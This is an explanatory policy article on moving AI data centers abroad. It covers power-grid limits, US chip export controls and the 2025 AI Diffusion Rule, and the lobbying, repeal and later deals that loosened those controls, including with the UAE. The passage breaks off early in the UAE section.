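# Moving AI data centers abroad: foreign power grids, US chip export rules and the deals that loosen them

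## What an AI data center needs, and when its chips need a US license

An AI data center is a building or group of buildings that houses large numbers of specialised processors for training AI models and running them for users. American companies design and buy most of these processors. The data centers can be built wherever there is enough electricity and a good network connection, and since about 2024 companies and governments have announced very large ones outside the United States, especially in the Persian Gulf and Southeast Asia. Offshoring here means putting AI computing capacity in another country when the company would otherwise have built it at home. A data center in Riyadh that serves Saudi banks doesn't count, because it would not have been built in the United States anyway.

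Power supply and US export controls limit the offshoring of AI data centers. The host country has to supply the power, and the largest planned sites need gigawatts (a gigawatt, or GW, is 1,000 megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of advanced AI chips, meaning processors powerful enough to fall under US rules on advanced computing.

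### Why companies look abroad

Companies build AI data centers abroad mostly to avoid waiting for power. A new American power plant has to apply to a grid operator, which studies how the plant would affect the network and charges for upgrades. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counted about 2,300 GW of generation and storage waiting to connect at the end of 2024, compared with about 1,280 GW of installed US capacity. For projects completed in 2024, the median time from application to commercial operation was about five years, double the median two decades earlier.

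Those numbers, which Energy Connects' *Market outlook* cites, are for power plants. A data center connects to the grid as a customer, through a separate process, so its wait can be shorter or longer. Much of the queue is also speculative, because developers file requests for more projects than they plan to build. Still, a utility cannot promise a gigawatt without the plants to generate it, so delays in connecting plants also delay data centers.

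Energy Connects, an energy trade publication, estimates that a project takes five to seven years to reach commercial operation in PJM or ERCOT, the grids of the mid-Atlantic region and Texas, and 18 months to get first power in Dhahran in Saudi Arabia or Ruwais in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). This kind of figure is the most quoted in the debate, but the comparison overstates the Gulf's advantage because it sets the finish of an American project against the start of a Gulf one. The publication also names no projects and produced the figures for an industry conference. Stargate UAE, the Abu Dhabi campus that OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 announced in May 2025, offers a rough check. Its schedule put the first 200 megawatts (MW), 4% of the 5 GW that the partners plan, in the third quarter of 2026. That is about 16 months after the announcement, which fits the estimate for first power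 but doesn't show how long the full campus will take.

Permits add to the delay. In late 2024 the AI-policy outlet Transformer reported that regulators had just blocked an Amazon deal to expand a data center with power from a neighboring nuclear plant, and that Meta had reportedly dropped a site after a rare bee species was found nearby. Residents also fight projects, usually over noise, water and electricity bills. Transformer cited a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that AI data centers worldwide would need another 130 GW by 2030, while American generation would grow by only 30 GW. The difference between those figures overstates the American gap, because some of the new demand would be in other countries.

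Foreign governments offer money as well as speed. Gulf states want industries that do not depend on oil, and their sovereign funds can pay for a campus outright. "There's a lot of money just waiting there," the semiconductor researcher Konstantin Pilz told Transformer. According to *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), the Emirati side of Stargate UAE provides land, capital and hosting, while OpenAI and other American firms supply the models and cloud services. It also helps that one government owns the power company and the land, issues the permits and controls the fund, whereas a developer in Texas has to get four or five separate parties to agree.

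American companies have ways to get power at home without waiting for a new grid connection, which weakens the case for building abroad. They buy sites that are already connected, and some generate their own electricity. The investment firm Brookfield has committed $5 billion to fuel cells from Bloom Energy for this purpose, Energy Connects reports. How much capacity goes abroad depends partly on how much power these workarounds can supply.

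### Which work can move

Training, the computation that produces a model, can easily run on another continent because nobody outside is waiting for an answer. Data goes in, and the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, come out at the end. The chips have to be close to each other because thousands of them work on one job for weeks and swap results many times a second.

Running the finished model is called inference, and much of it is bulk work, such as sorting millions of documents overnight, generating training data for the next model, or running an AI agent for an hour on a software task. Light in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a 12,000-kilometer cable route adds about 120 milliseconds to a round trip. That delay is negligible for an hour-long job. It also matters little in ordinary chat, where a written reply takes seconds to generate.

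Live voice, code completion that must appear between keystrokes, and the control of machines have to run near their users. Delay alone seems to prevent fairly little other work from moving abroad. Laws keep some work in the country regardless of speed, such as handling hospital records or government contracts that require domestic processing. Companies rarely publish how their computing divides among these uses, so any figure for the share that could move is a guess.

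Training the most advanced models is the easiest AI work to move abroad, but it also worries security specialists most, because anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. Several of the people Transformer interviewed expected weights to be easier to steal abroad.

### What a site needs, and what makes a grid weak

An AI data center first needs firm power, meaning power that is available at every hour whatever the weather. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, so the site also needs cooling. Liquid carries the heat away from the chips, and chillers or evaporating water release it outdoors. Cooling costs more at a desert site than at a Nordic one. The site needs fiber along at least two separate routes, so that one cut cable does not disconnect it. It also needs the chips, which cost more than the building around them, and the capital to buy them. Staff are the easiest of these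 to bring in from abroad. Construction takes thousands of workers for a few years, and operation takes a few hundred technicians and engineers.

Engineers judge whether a grid can carry such a site first of all by its reserve margin, the generating capacity beyond the highest expected demand, as a share of that demand:

reserve margin = (capacity − peak demand) ÷ peak demand

A country with 11.5 GW of dependable capacity and a peak demand of 10 GW has a margin of 15%, which many planners would accept. Connecting a 1 GW data center that runs day and night would raise the peak to 11 GW and cut the margin to 4.5%, so the failure of one large power station on a hot evening would cause blackouts. On a grid ten times the size, the same data center would cut the margin from 15% to just under 14%.

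A country with ample spare generating capacity on paper can still struggle to supply data centers. Old plants and badly maintained lines cause frequent outages. Power may also be far from where it is needed. Vietnam's hydroelectric capacity is mostly in the north, while its data center demand is emerging in the south, so Energy Connects treats the transmission corridor between them as the real limit. Fuel can also run short. Thailand gets roughly 60% of its electricity from natural gas, and a country that imports gas by ship can have plenty of plants but no fuel for them. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz put this kind of pressure on deliveries to Asia. Thailand's Board of Investment approved 36 data center projects in 2025, worth about $23 billion, but according to Energy Connects, the firm generation due by 2028 covers only a fraction of what those projects would draw at full size.

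A site with its own gas turbines or fuel cells hardly needs the grid, but it still needs fuel and gives up some of the location's cost advantage. Batteries can cover outages lasting from seconds to hours. Running a 1 GW site for four hours takes 4 gigawatt-hours of storage, which is a very large installation and still wouldn't carry the site through a drought or a week without gas.

The third remedy, flexible load, is comparatively cheap. The operator cuts consumption when the grid is short of power. In the example above, a site that agreed to halve its draw in the peak hours would add 0.5 GW to the peak instead of 1 GW, and the margin would stay at 9.5%. With fifty such hours a year, the site would lose well under 1% of its annual computing. Training and bulk inference suit this arrangement well, since the operator can save a training job and resume it later, but a voice service cannot shut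 down for the evening. Training and bulk inference are also the easiest work to move abroad, and the easiest for a weak grid to support.

### From one gigawatt to chips and terawatt-hours

Some announcements give a site's size in gigawatts and others in chips. Converting between the two takes two assumptions. The values used here are round engineering figures, and real sites differ from them.

The power an AI data center needs for a given number of chips depends on the power per chip and the site's overhead. Nvidia's GB300, the chip that several Gulf agreements specify, comes in racks of 72 that draw around 140 kilowatts (kW), including the ordinary processors and switches in the rack. That is a little over 1.9 kW per chip, or about 2 kW with storage and the wider network. Overhead is the ratio of all the power that enters the facility to the power that reaches the computers, and cooling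 accounts for most of the difference. At a modern site in a warm climate, the ratio might be 1.25.

chips = 1,000,000 kW ÷ (1.25 × 2 kW) = 400,000

One gigawatt could run about 500,000 chips under more favourable assumptions (1.8 kW per chip and an overhead factor of 1.1), or about 290,000 under less favourable ones (2.5 kW and 1.4). Newer chips tend to draw more power each, so a gigawatt runs fewer of them with each generation, even as the computing power rises.

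Annual energy needs one more number, utilization, here the average draw as a share of the maximum. Energy Connects assumes 80% for a large AI campus. A year has 8,760 hours, so:

energy = 1 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.8 ≈ 7,000 gigawatt-hours = 7 terawatt-hours (TWh)

Multiplying the number of chips by the power each needs helps check the capacity claimed in press releases. Chavez reports about 100,000 GB300 chips for a 1 GW first phase in Abu Dhabi, and 18,000 for a planned 500 MW cluster in Saudi Arabia. At 2.5 kW of facility power per chip, those chips would use 250 MW and 45 MW. The chip counts are probably for early deliveries, and the power figures for the eventual campuses. The 250 MW for Abu Dhabi is close to the 200 MW of the first block at Stargate UAE.

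Energy Connects puts industrial power in the Gulf at 3 to 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, against more than 15 cents in Germany, Ireland and parts of Britain. It calculates that a 500 MW campus would save $5.78 billion over 15 years compared with Europe, and concludes that nothing else in a project's finances could make up the difference. American industrial customers pay less than that, about 8 or 9 cents on average. With a gap of 4.5 cents, a 1 GW site would save about $315 million a year by moving from the United States to the Gulf, or roughly $800 per chip. Each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, so an American company would probably give up that saving to have its chips running a year sooner.

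### How US export control reaches the chips

An export control makes moving a good depend on a government's permission. US controls cover the first shipment out of the country (an export), a later shipment from one foreign country to another (a reexport) and a change of hands inside a foreign country (an in-country transfer). The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first applied them to AI chips in October 2022, targeting China, and tightened the rules in October 2023. BIS's *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules* (2024) lists weapons design, military decision-making, signals intelligence and mass surveillance among the uses the agency wanted to hinder.

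Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of them, and a chip shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia never enters the United States. US law still covers it under the foreign direct product rule, which applies US regulations to a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it is made in a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Every leading chip factory relies on American machines, and chip designers rely on American design software, so in practice the rule covers all advanced AI chips, including those from non-American designers. BIS kept the rule's worldwide scope for advanced computing when it rewrote other parts of the regulations in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

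Whether a given chip counts as advanced depends mainly on its total processing performance, or TPP. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced the measure after companies complained that the older one, bits multiplied by trillions of operations per second, never defined an "operation". The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step is one multiplication and one addition, which is why the formula multiplies by 2. Bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip does about 495 trillion steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP, so quoting the 8-bit speed instead would not lower its score. If a chip's TPP differs between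 bit lengths, the highest value counts.

The main threshold is a total processing performance of 4,800. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, is just above it, and any chip a company would now put in a new AI data center is far above it. Less powerful chips can also fall under the controls if their performance per square millimeter is high enough, which stops designers from avoiding the controls by splitting one large chip into several small ones.

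Whether a chip needs a license also depends on its destination. BIS sorts countries into lists called country groups, and a country can be in several. Group A:5 contains close partners, and A:6 contains a second set of friendly countries. D:1 covers countries of national-security concern, D:4 covers countries of concern over missile technology, and D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Advanced AI chips need a license for countries in D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless the country is also in A:5 or A:6. Chips going to a Gulf state can therefore need a license because the state is in D:4.

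Until recently the federal code was broader than this. In June 2026 it still required a license to send the strongest chips to any country, according to eCFR's *Regional stability*. That requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which sorted the world into three tiers. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but formally removed it only in November 2026.

A license is BIS's permission for a particular shipment or set of shipments. The exporter applies, and officials review the buyer and the use and can approve, refuse or attach conditions. A license exception is a standing permission in the regulations. The license requirement still exists, but an exporter that meets the published conditions can ship without applying, and keeps records to prove it met them. In July 2026, the UAE moved off the D lists and into A:5. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable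 Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) made more exceptions available for exports to the country but kept the license requirement for AI chips, unless the recipient is a government agency or company that BIS has approved by name.

A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau needs a license for these chips wherever its data center stands. This has been the rule since November 2023, and BIS (2026) restated it in guidance in May 2026. For years, the same company could rent computing power instead. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (Wiley Rein, 2026), BIS had concluded in 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, and its controls did not stop a foreign data center from serving Chinese customers. On November 19, 2026, a new rule began requiring licenses for large-scale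 rentals of this kind.

### Which destinations need a license

The same November rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), added five countries that BIS considers likely routes for diversion, in which chips are passed on to buyers who could not have received them directly. Chips for China still need a license, but the review has become less strict. Since January, officials have weighed applications for chips of about the class of Nvidia's H200, which is one generation older than the GB300, case by case under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

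Position for advanced AI chips as of December 2026:

| Destination or buyer | License needed? | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| China and other arms-embargoed countries (D:5), and Macau, which the rules name separately | Yes | Case-by-case review of H200-class chips for China and Macau |
| Other D:1 and D:4 countries outside A:5 and A:6, such as Saudi Arabia | Yes | |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | Not for government agencies and approved companies |
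| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | Yes, since November 19, 2026 | Not for companies with a US headquarters or US parent, if the exporter files reports |
| Most other countries, such as Germany, Japan, India and Kenya | No | |
| Companies with headquarters or parent in a D:5 country or Macau, anywhere | Yes | |
| Data centers anywhere that rent large amounts of computing to such companies | Yes, since November 19, 2026 | Not for commercial recommender systems |

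Separate controls on military end uses and on blacklisted companies apply everywhere, including in the countries marked "No".

For an American company choosing a site, the qualifications in the table matter more than the middle column. The company can send its own chips to a data center in Malaysia without a license if the exporter reports the shipment, but a Malaysian competitor there has to apply for one. The American company also has to apply in Saudi Arabia, because the exclusion for US-headquartered firms covers only the five countries that BIS added in November.

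## The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 and the lobbying against it

American companies' advantage in Malaysia is a remnant of a much larger scheme. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It capped how much AI computing power most countries could buy and how much of its own computing power an American company could install abroad. BIS never enforced the caps, but no other US export rule has dealt so directly with offshoring. Companies and officials still use the arguments they made over it.

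In its announcement, the White House called it essential "that we do not offshore this critical technology". Jake Sullivan, then national security advisor, described the aim more loosely in BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), saying that the infrastructure for training the most advanced models should stay in the United States and closely allied countries. Sullivan's description would allow an American data center in Norway, which the White House's wording would count as offshoring. The rule itself was closer to Sullivan's version.

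### Three tiers and a quota

The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies, among them Canada, Japan, Germany, Norway and Taiwan, and buyers from those countries faced no limit within the tier. The bottom tier consisted of the arms-embargoed countries and Macau, where BIS would refuse applications by default. About 120 countries fell in between, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. They included India, Malaysia, Kenya and the Gulf states, but also Switzerland, Israel and Poland.

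Each middle-tier country got a quota of 790 million TPP, as Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) explains. Officials would normally approve licenses until the country's total reached the quota, and refuse them after that. A government could double its quota by giving Washington satisfactory security commitments. A buyer that took no more than 26.9 million TPP in a year needed no license, and its order did not count against the quota.

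Anyone who wanted to build on a larger scale had to become an approved operator, a data center company that BIS had vetted for physical, network and personnel security. BIS planned two programs, "national" and "universal." A national operator could come from any country outside the bottom tier and would get its own allowance in each country where BIS approved it. A universal operator had to come from the top tier. It could build almost anywhere without further licenses, but it had to keep at least 75% of its advanced chips in the United States and the 18 allies, and could put no more than 7% in any one other country. An American universal operator also had to keep at least half of its chips at home. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms that neither kind of operator's chips counted toward the host country's quota.

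The rule also required licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, the first US control of this kind.

### How large a cluster the quota allowed

Take a middle-tier country with no security agreement and no approved operator. The standard AI chip when BIS wrote the rule was Nvidia's H100, which has a TPP of about 15,800:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 chips

The White House gave the same figure. An H100 needs roughly 1.6 kW, including its server and cooling, so the whole country could have run about 80 MW of these chips.

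The quota was set in computing power, so newer chips would have used it up faster. A GB300 performs about 7,500 trillion multiply-accumulate steps a second on 4-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 2 × 7,500 × 4 = 60,000. The quota would then have covered about 13,000 of these chips, shared among all the country's buyers without approved status. At 2.5 kW each, they would draw 33 MW, about a thirtieth of the power of a one-gigawatt site.

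The other routes allowed more:

| Route into a middle-tier country | Limit | In GB300 chips | Facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small order, per buyer per year | 26.9 million TPP | about 450 | 1 MW |
| Country quota | 790 million TPP | about 13,000 | 33 MW |
| Country quota with a security agreement | 1.58 billion TPP | about 26,000 | 66 MW |
| National operator, per company and country, through 2027 | 320,000 H100-class chips | about 84,000 | 210 MW |
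| Universal operator with 1 million GB300s worldwide | 7% of its chips | 70,000 | 175 MW |

BIS set the national operators' allowance one generation behind what it thought a company needed to train the most advanced models, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. An Emirati company with national status could have built a data center the size of Stargate UAE's first 200 MW block, but not one close to the planned 5 GW.

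The universal operator in the table would have had to keep 500,000 of its million chips in the United States. It could have put up to 250,000 in middle-tier countries, but the 7% per-country limit would have required at least four countries to hold that many. To fill a one-gigawatt site in a single middle-tier country with its own chips, a company would have needed about 5.7 million GB300s worldwide, far more computing power than any company had when BIS wrote the rule. Several operators could have shared one site, each within its own 7%, so the limit did not rule out gigawatt campuses in the Gulf.

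Norway, Canada or Japan could have taken much more. An American operator could place up to half of its computing in allied countries, and could put that entire half in one of them. For a company that wanted to avoid the wait for an American grid connection, the rule mainly narrowed the choice of destination.

### Who fought the rule and who backed it

Chip makers had the most to lose, because every quota limited their sales. Nvidia argued that the rule would manipulate market outcomes and weaken American technological leadership, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls*. Lisa Su, chief executive of Nvidia's rival AMD, later told a Senate committee that she was happy to see the rule go, and asked for simple rules that still let allies use American technology.

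The cloud companies wanted different things. Before the rule was published, Oracle, which was expanding quickly outside the United States, called a draft one of the most destructive rules the American technology industry had ever faced. Microsoft asked for less. In February 2025 it urged the new administration to drop the quantity limits on middle-tier countries but keep the security standards. Microsoft was an obvious candidate for universal status, and strict standards would have hindered smaller foreign competitors.

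The AI labs were split over the rule. Sam Altman of OpenAI told senators that "winning diffusion instead of stopping diffusion" seemed the right way to think about the problem, though he added that this did not mean having no guardrails. Anthropic supported the rule in an April 2025 comment to BIS, but wanted to tighten it by lowering the limit on orders that needed no license, because smugglers could split a large purchase into many small ones. It also asked for more enforcement funding and proposed letting middle-tier countries with secure data centers earn larger quotas through agreements with Washington. Nvidia responded by mocking Anthropic's accounts of how smugglers hid chips.

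Anthropic and OpenAI both rent their chips or buy them through partners, and both would have gained from keeping computing power away from foreign competitors. But OpenAI was about to announce a campus in Abu Dhabi, and Anthropic had no comparable project. Commercial interest may explain part of the split, though Anthropic had argued for tight chip controls on security grounds well before this rule.

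Morrison Foerster reported at the time that European officials feared the rule would limit their access to chips. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier, so a company in Warsaw faced limits that one in Berlin did not, although goods move freely between the two cities. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a research institute in Washington, warned that the rule would alienate partners. In RAND's *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, Heim (2025) treated the rule as an attempt to build an American-led AI ecosystem abroad and asked whether export controls could do that.

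Lobbying disclosures give only a rough idea of the scale of the effort, because a company reports its total spending each quarter and the issues it raised but doesn't divide the total among them. For 2024, while officials were drafting the rule, Nvidia reported about $640,000, Anthropic about $720,000 and OpenAI about $1.8 million. Anthropic, the rule's best-known corporate supporter, reported more than Nvidia, its loudest opponent, so the spending disclosed for that year does not explain what happened to the rule.

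### The arguments and the later evidence

Because BIS never applied the quotas, nobody knows what a country would have done on reaching one. The evidence on each argument is indirect.

The opponents' most effective argument was that buyers who could not get American chips would turn to Chinese ones. Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, would then gain customers, revenue and software developers, and the United States would lose its influence over how the buyers' countries used AI. This could happen only if Huawei had chips to spare, and in 2025 it had few. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official who oversaw the end of the Diffusion Rule, told Congress in June that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, and that most or all would go to buyers in China. The one well-known plan to use Huawei chips in a foreign government project was in Malaysia. It involved 3,000 chips, a small fraction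 of the 50,000 H100s the quota would have allowed. A Malaysian minister announced the plan in May 2025, and her office withdrew the remarks within a day or so.

Chinese companies' own behavior also suggests that Chinese chips can't easily replace Nvidia's. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 GW have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary. Chinese buyers would probably not take the trouble and risk of obtaining them if they could get enough equally good chips at home. If the estimate is right, Gulf and Southeast Asian buyers have so far had little reason to prefer Chinese chips.

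The argument is stronger over a longer period. Huawei's output could grow, and a country that builds its first large data centers around one company's chips and software will find it expensive to switch later. The Trump administration acted on this risk in two ways. On the day it dropped the Diffusion Rule, BIS also warned companies worldwide that using certain Huawei Ascend chips could break US export law, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology and without permission (National Law Review, *BIS Issues Four Key Updates on Advanced Computing and AI Export Controls*, 2025). Then in July 2025 President Trump ordered a program to promote exports of complete American AI systems, with chips, models and services sold together. One stated purpose of the order is to reduce other countries' dependence on adversaries' AI (Federal Register, 2025). But a country can depend on Chinese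 AI without using Chinese chips, because a data center full of Nvidia processors can run a free Chinese model, and looser chip exports do nothing to prevent that.

Opponents had a stronger case when they warned that the tiers would offend friendly governments. BIS itself later complained that the rule had downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status", in a statement quoted by Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks. Poland and Portugal are NATO allies, and officials had no simple way to explain why the rule put them in a lower tier than Ireland, which isn't one. But the rule lasted only four months, and no government is known to have broken off an AI project with an American company over it. The United States also went back to naming countries in November 2026, when it listed five as diversion risks, though that list offends far fewer governments than the middle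 tier did.

A further objection was that BIS could not enforce the quotas. Counting licensed chips is fairly easy, and BIS had already put up a web page to track each country's total. Tracking chips after delivery is much harder, and SemiAnalysis's estimate suggests that large numbers got past even the older and simpler ban on China. Quotas also count chips by location, but customers can rent them from anywhere, so a company in a country that had used up its quota could have rented computing power in Japan. Quotas would have been better at limiting where companies built data centers than at limiting who used them. That is a smaller defect in a rule partly meant to prevent offshoring than it would be in one aimed only at China.

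Supporters of the rule mainly argued that without caps, computing would move abroad. There have been no caps since May 2025, and companies have announced projects well beyond the limits the rule would have set. The 100,000 GB300 chips reported for the first phase in Abu Dhabi amount to 6 billion TPP, more than seven times the standard country quota. But the larger figures for the Gulf are still plans, and under the rule an American universal operator with 1.4 million such chips could have put 100,000 of them in the Emirates. The record so far supports the weaker claim that the caps would have prevented the largest campuses from reaching full size under one owner and given American operators a stronger position in the deals. The announcements alone don't show whether projects abroad have replaced American ones or added to them.

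### From non-enforcement to repeal

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply. On May 13, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. That same week, the United States and the UAE agreed on the Abu Dhabi campus.

BIS never issued the replacement. It sent one to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, but withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The Diffusion Rule therefore stayed in the federal code. It had moved the 2023 license requirement for companies with Chinese parents from one part of the code to another, so exporters asked BIS whether its promise not to enforce the new rule had also suspended the old requirement, according to Holland & Knight (2026). BIS did not answer until May 2026, when it said the old requirement still applied.

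In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to examine the announcement, Pillsbury notes. GAO concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that a blanket refusal to enforce a rule is itself a rule, which BIS should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. BIS had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion. GAO's decision did not revive the quotas.

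BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, in a rule that also restricted the renting of chips to Chinese companies. The repeal removed the country tiers and quotas, the approved-operator programs, the exception for small orders and the control on model weights, according to Gayed (2026) in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter. BIS kept an exception that lets chips move between factories and suppliers during manufacture, Morrison Foerster reports.

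### How much of this lobbying caused

Industry clearly supplied arguments that the government then used. When BIS abandoned the rule, it said the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with requirements, which is close to what Nvidia had been saying since January. But officials who had already decided on other grounds would also use the best arguments available, so the similarity doesn't show that lobbying caused the decision.

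BIS announced the rescission on May 13, two days before the comment period closed, so it did not wait to weigh all the written comments. Altman and Su testified the week before the announcement, but the decision was already known by then, so their testimony cannot explain it. Su was already speaking of the rule as rescinded, and Nvidia had put out a statement that same week welcoming its end.

Industry had made the same case to the Biden administration, which published the rule anyway. By May the companies and their arguments had barely changed, but Trump had replaced Biden. His administration disliked Biden's AI policy in general and wanted large investment deals in the Gulf, which quotas on the UAE and Saudi Arabia would have complicated. The reversal probably required a change of government, but that may not have been enough, since the Trump administration kept most of Biden's chip controls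 on China and could have kept a modified version of this rule as well. Lobbying may have persuaded it to drop the rule instead, and the compliance date forced a quick choice. Nobody has published evidence that would settle the question, such as internal memos or testimony from the officials involved.

There is even less reason to credit lobbying with the formal removal in November 2026. It changed little for most companies, because BIS had ignored the quotas for 18 months, and it came with new restrictions the chip industry had not asked for. Unusually, BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

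### The H200 decision

The link between a company and a decision is clearer with Nvidia's H200, a chip that BIS had effectively barred from China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued for months, publicly and privately, that the controls were handing the Chinese market to Huawei. He met President Trump in Washington on December 3, 2025. Five days later, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. AMD and Intel would get the same terms for similar chips.

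On January 15, 2026, BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of H200-class chips to China and Macau. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* sets out the conditions. A chip qualifies if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second, which includes the H200 and excludes Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. The exporter may send China no more than half of the computing power it ships to American customers. An independent American laboratory has to check every shipment.

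The government collects its 25% as a tariff. Only chips exported from the United States qualify for the easier review, so those made in Taiwan must first enter the country, where they are subject to import duty. US law forbids charging a fee for an export license, and ArentFox Schiff suggests that this arrangement may be how the government avoids that ban.

Nvidia's influence on the decision is hard to doubt, because Trump named its product and announced terms that only make sense as a bargain with the company. The trade truce with China was another reason, and it is difficult to say how much each contributed. The decision also tested the Chinese-substitute argument in China itself. If China's government had wanted its companies to stay dependent on Nvidia's chips, it would have welcomed the offer, but lawyers at ArentFox Schiff doubted from the start that Beijing would let its companies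 buy them.

Direct sales to China could reduce Chinese companies' need to rent chips in Malaysia or elsewhere, which would free some foreign capacity for other customers. But the chips available there are often newer than the H200, so Chinese companies still had a reason to rent.

### Chip bills in Congress

Lawmakers who opposed such sales first proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chip makers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China or other arms-embargoed countries. Nvidia lobbied against it. Microsoft supported it publicly, and Amazon's cloud division reportedly did so in private. Microsoft had fought the Diffusion Rule only months earlier, but the two positions are consistent, because a cloud company wants plenty of chips and the freedom to put them anywhere. The Senate included the measure in its version of the annual defense bill in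 October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final text that December, in the same week as Trump's H200 announcement. The H200 rule kept some of the measure's substance by requiring exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay American orders.

A year later, the balance in Congress has shifted. The text of the new defense bill, released on December 8, 2026, contains three measures on chips but not the GAIN AI Act. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, the Chip Security Act would make businesses track their chips to combat smuggling, and the MATCH Act would press allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment.

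The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. BIS already refuses these sales in practice, because the chips are too powerful for the easier review under the H200 rule. But Trump changed the H200 policy with an announcement, and the bill would prevent him from doing the same for Blackwell until the ban expired. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under Biden, said the bill would also make the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access to AI chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). BIS has required these licenses since November, but it could withdraw its own rule. Of the three measures, chip tracking could matter most to data centers outside China, because an operator in Johor or Riyadh might have to show that its processors were still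 there.

Lobbying and scandal both affected the bill. McGuire said the MATCH Act had been softened but did not say at whose request. The chip measures gained support after revelations of Huang's past relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer of Nvidia chips. US officials accuse the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Huang told Congress in early December that he had not shared sensitive information.

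Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures for the first time on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his was the last approval the sponsors needed to attach them to the defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures were far more likely to pass as part of it than as a separate chip bill. When the text came out on December 8, the measures were not yet law, but the House expected to vote within days.

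## The United Arab Emirates: how a bilateral deal opened the chip supply

When BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, the UAE still could not buy American AI chips freely, because an older license requirement covered the country. Washington lifted that requirement 14 months later, but only for the Emirati government and ten named companies. In the meantime, American officials used the approvals to bargain over investment and security, and the war with Iran gave the UAE something else to offer.

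### The 2023 requirement and G42's Chinese suppliers

In October 2023 BIS extended its chip controls beyond China to several other country groups. The UAE was in one of them, the missile-technology group D:4, so Nvidia and AMD needed a license to sell their best chips there. The National (2024), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported that the controls halted shipments to parts of the Middle East.

American officials worried that China would gain access to Emirati data centers, and G42, the largest Emirati AI company, had ties to Chinese companies. The Abu Dhabi group builds data centers and sells AI services, partly through its cloud subsidiary Core42. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. G42 had equipped its data centers with Huawei hardware, and its investment arm held about $100 million of shares in ByteDance,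 the Chinese parent of TikTok, according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026). In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would phase out purchases from Huawei, Fortune (2023) reported.

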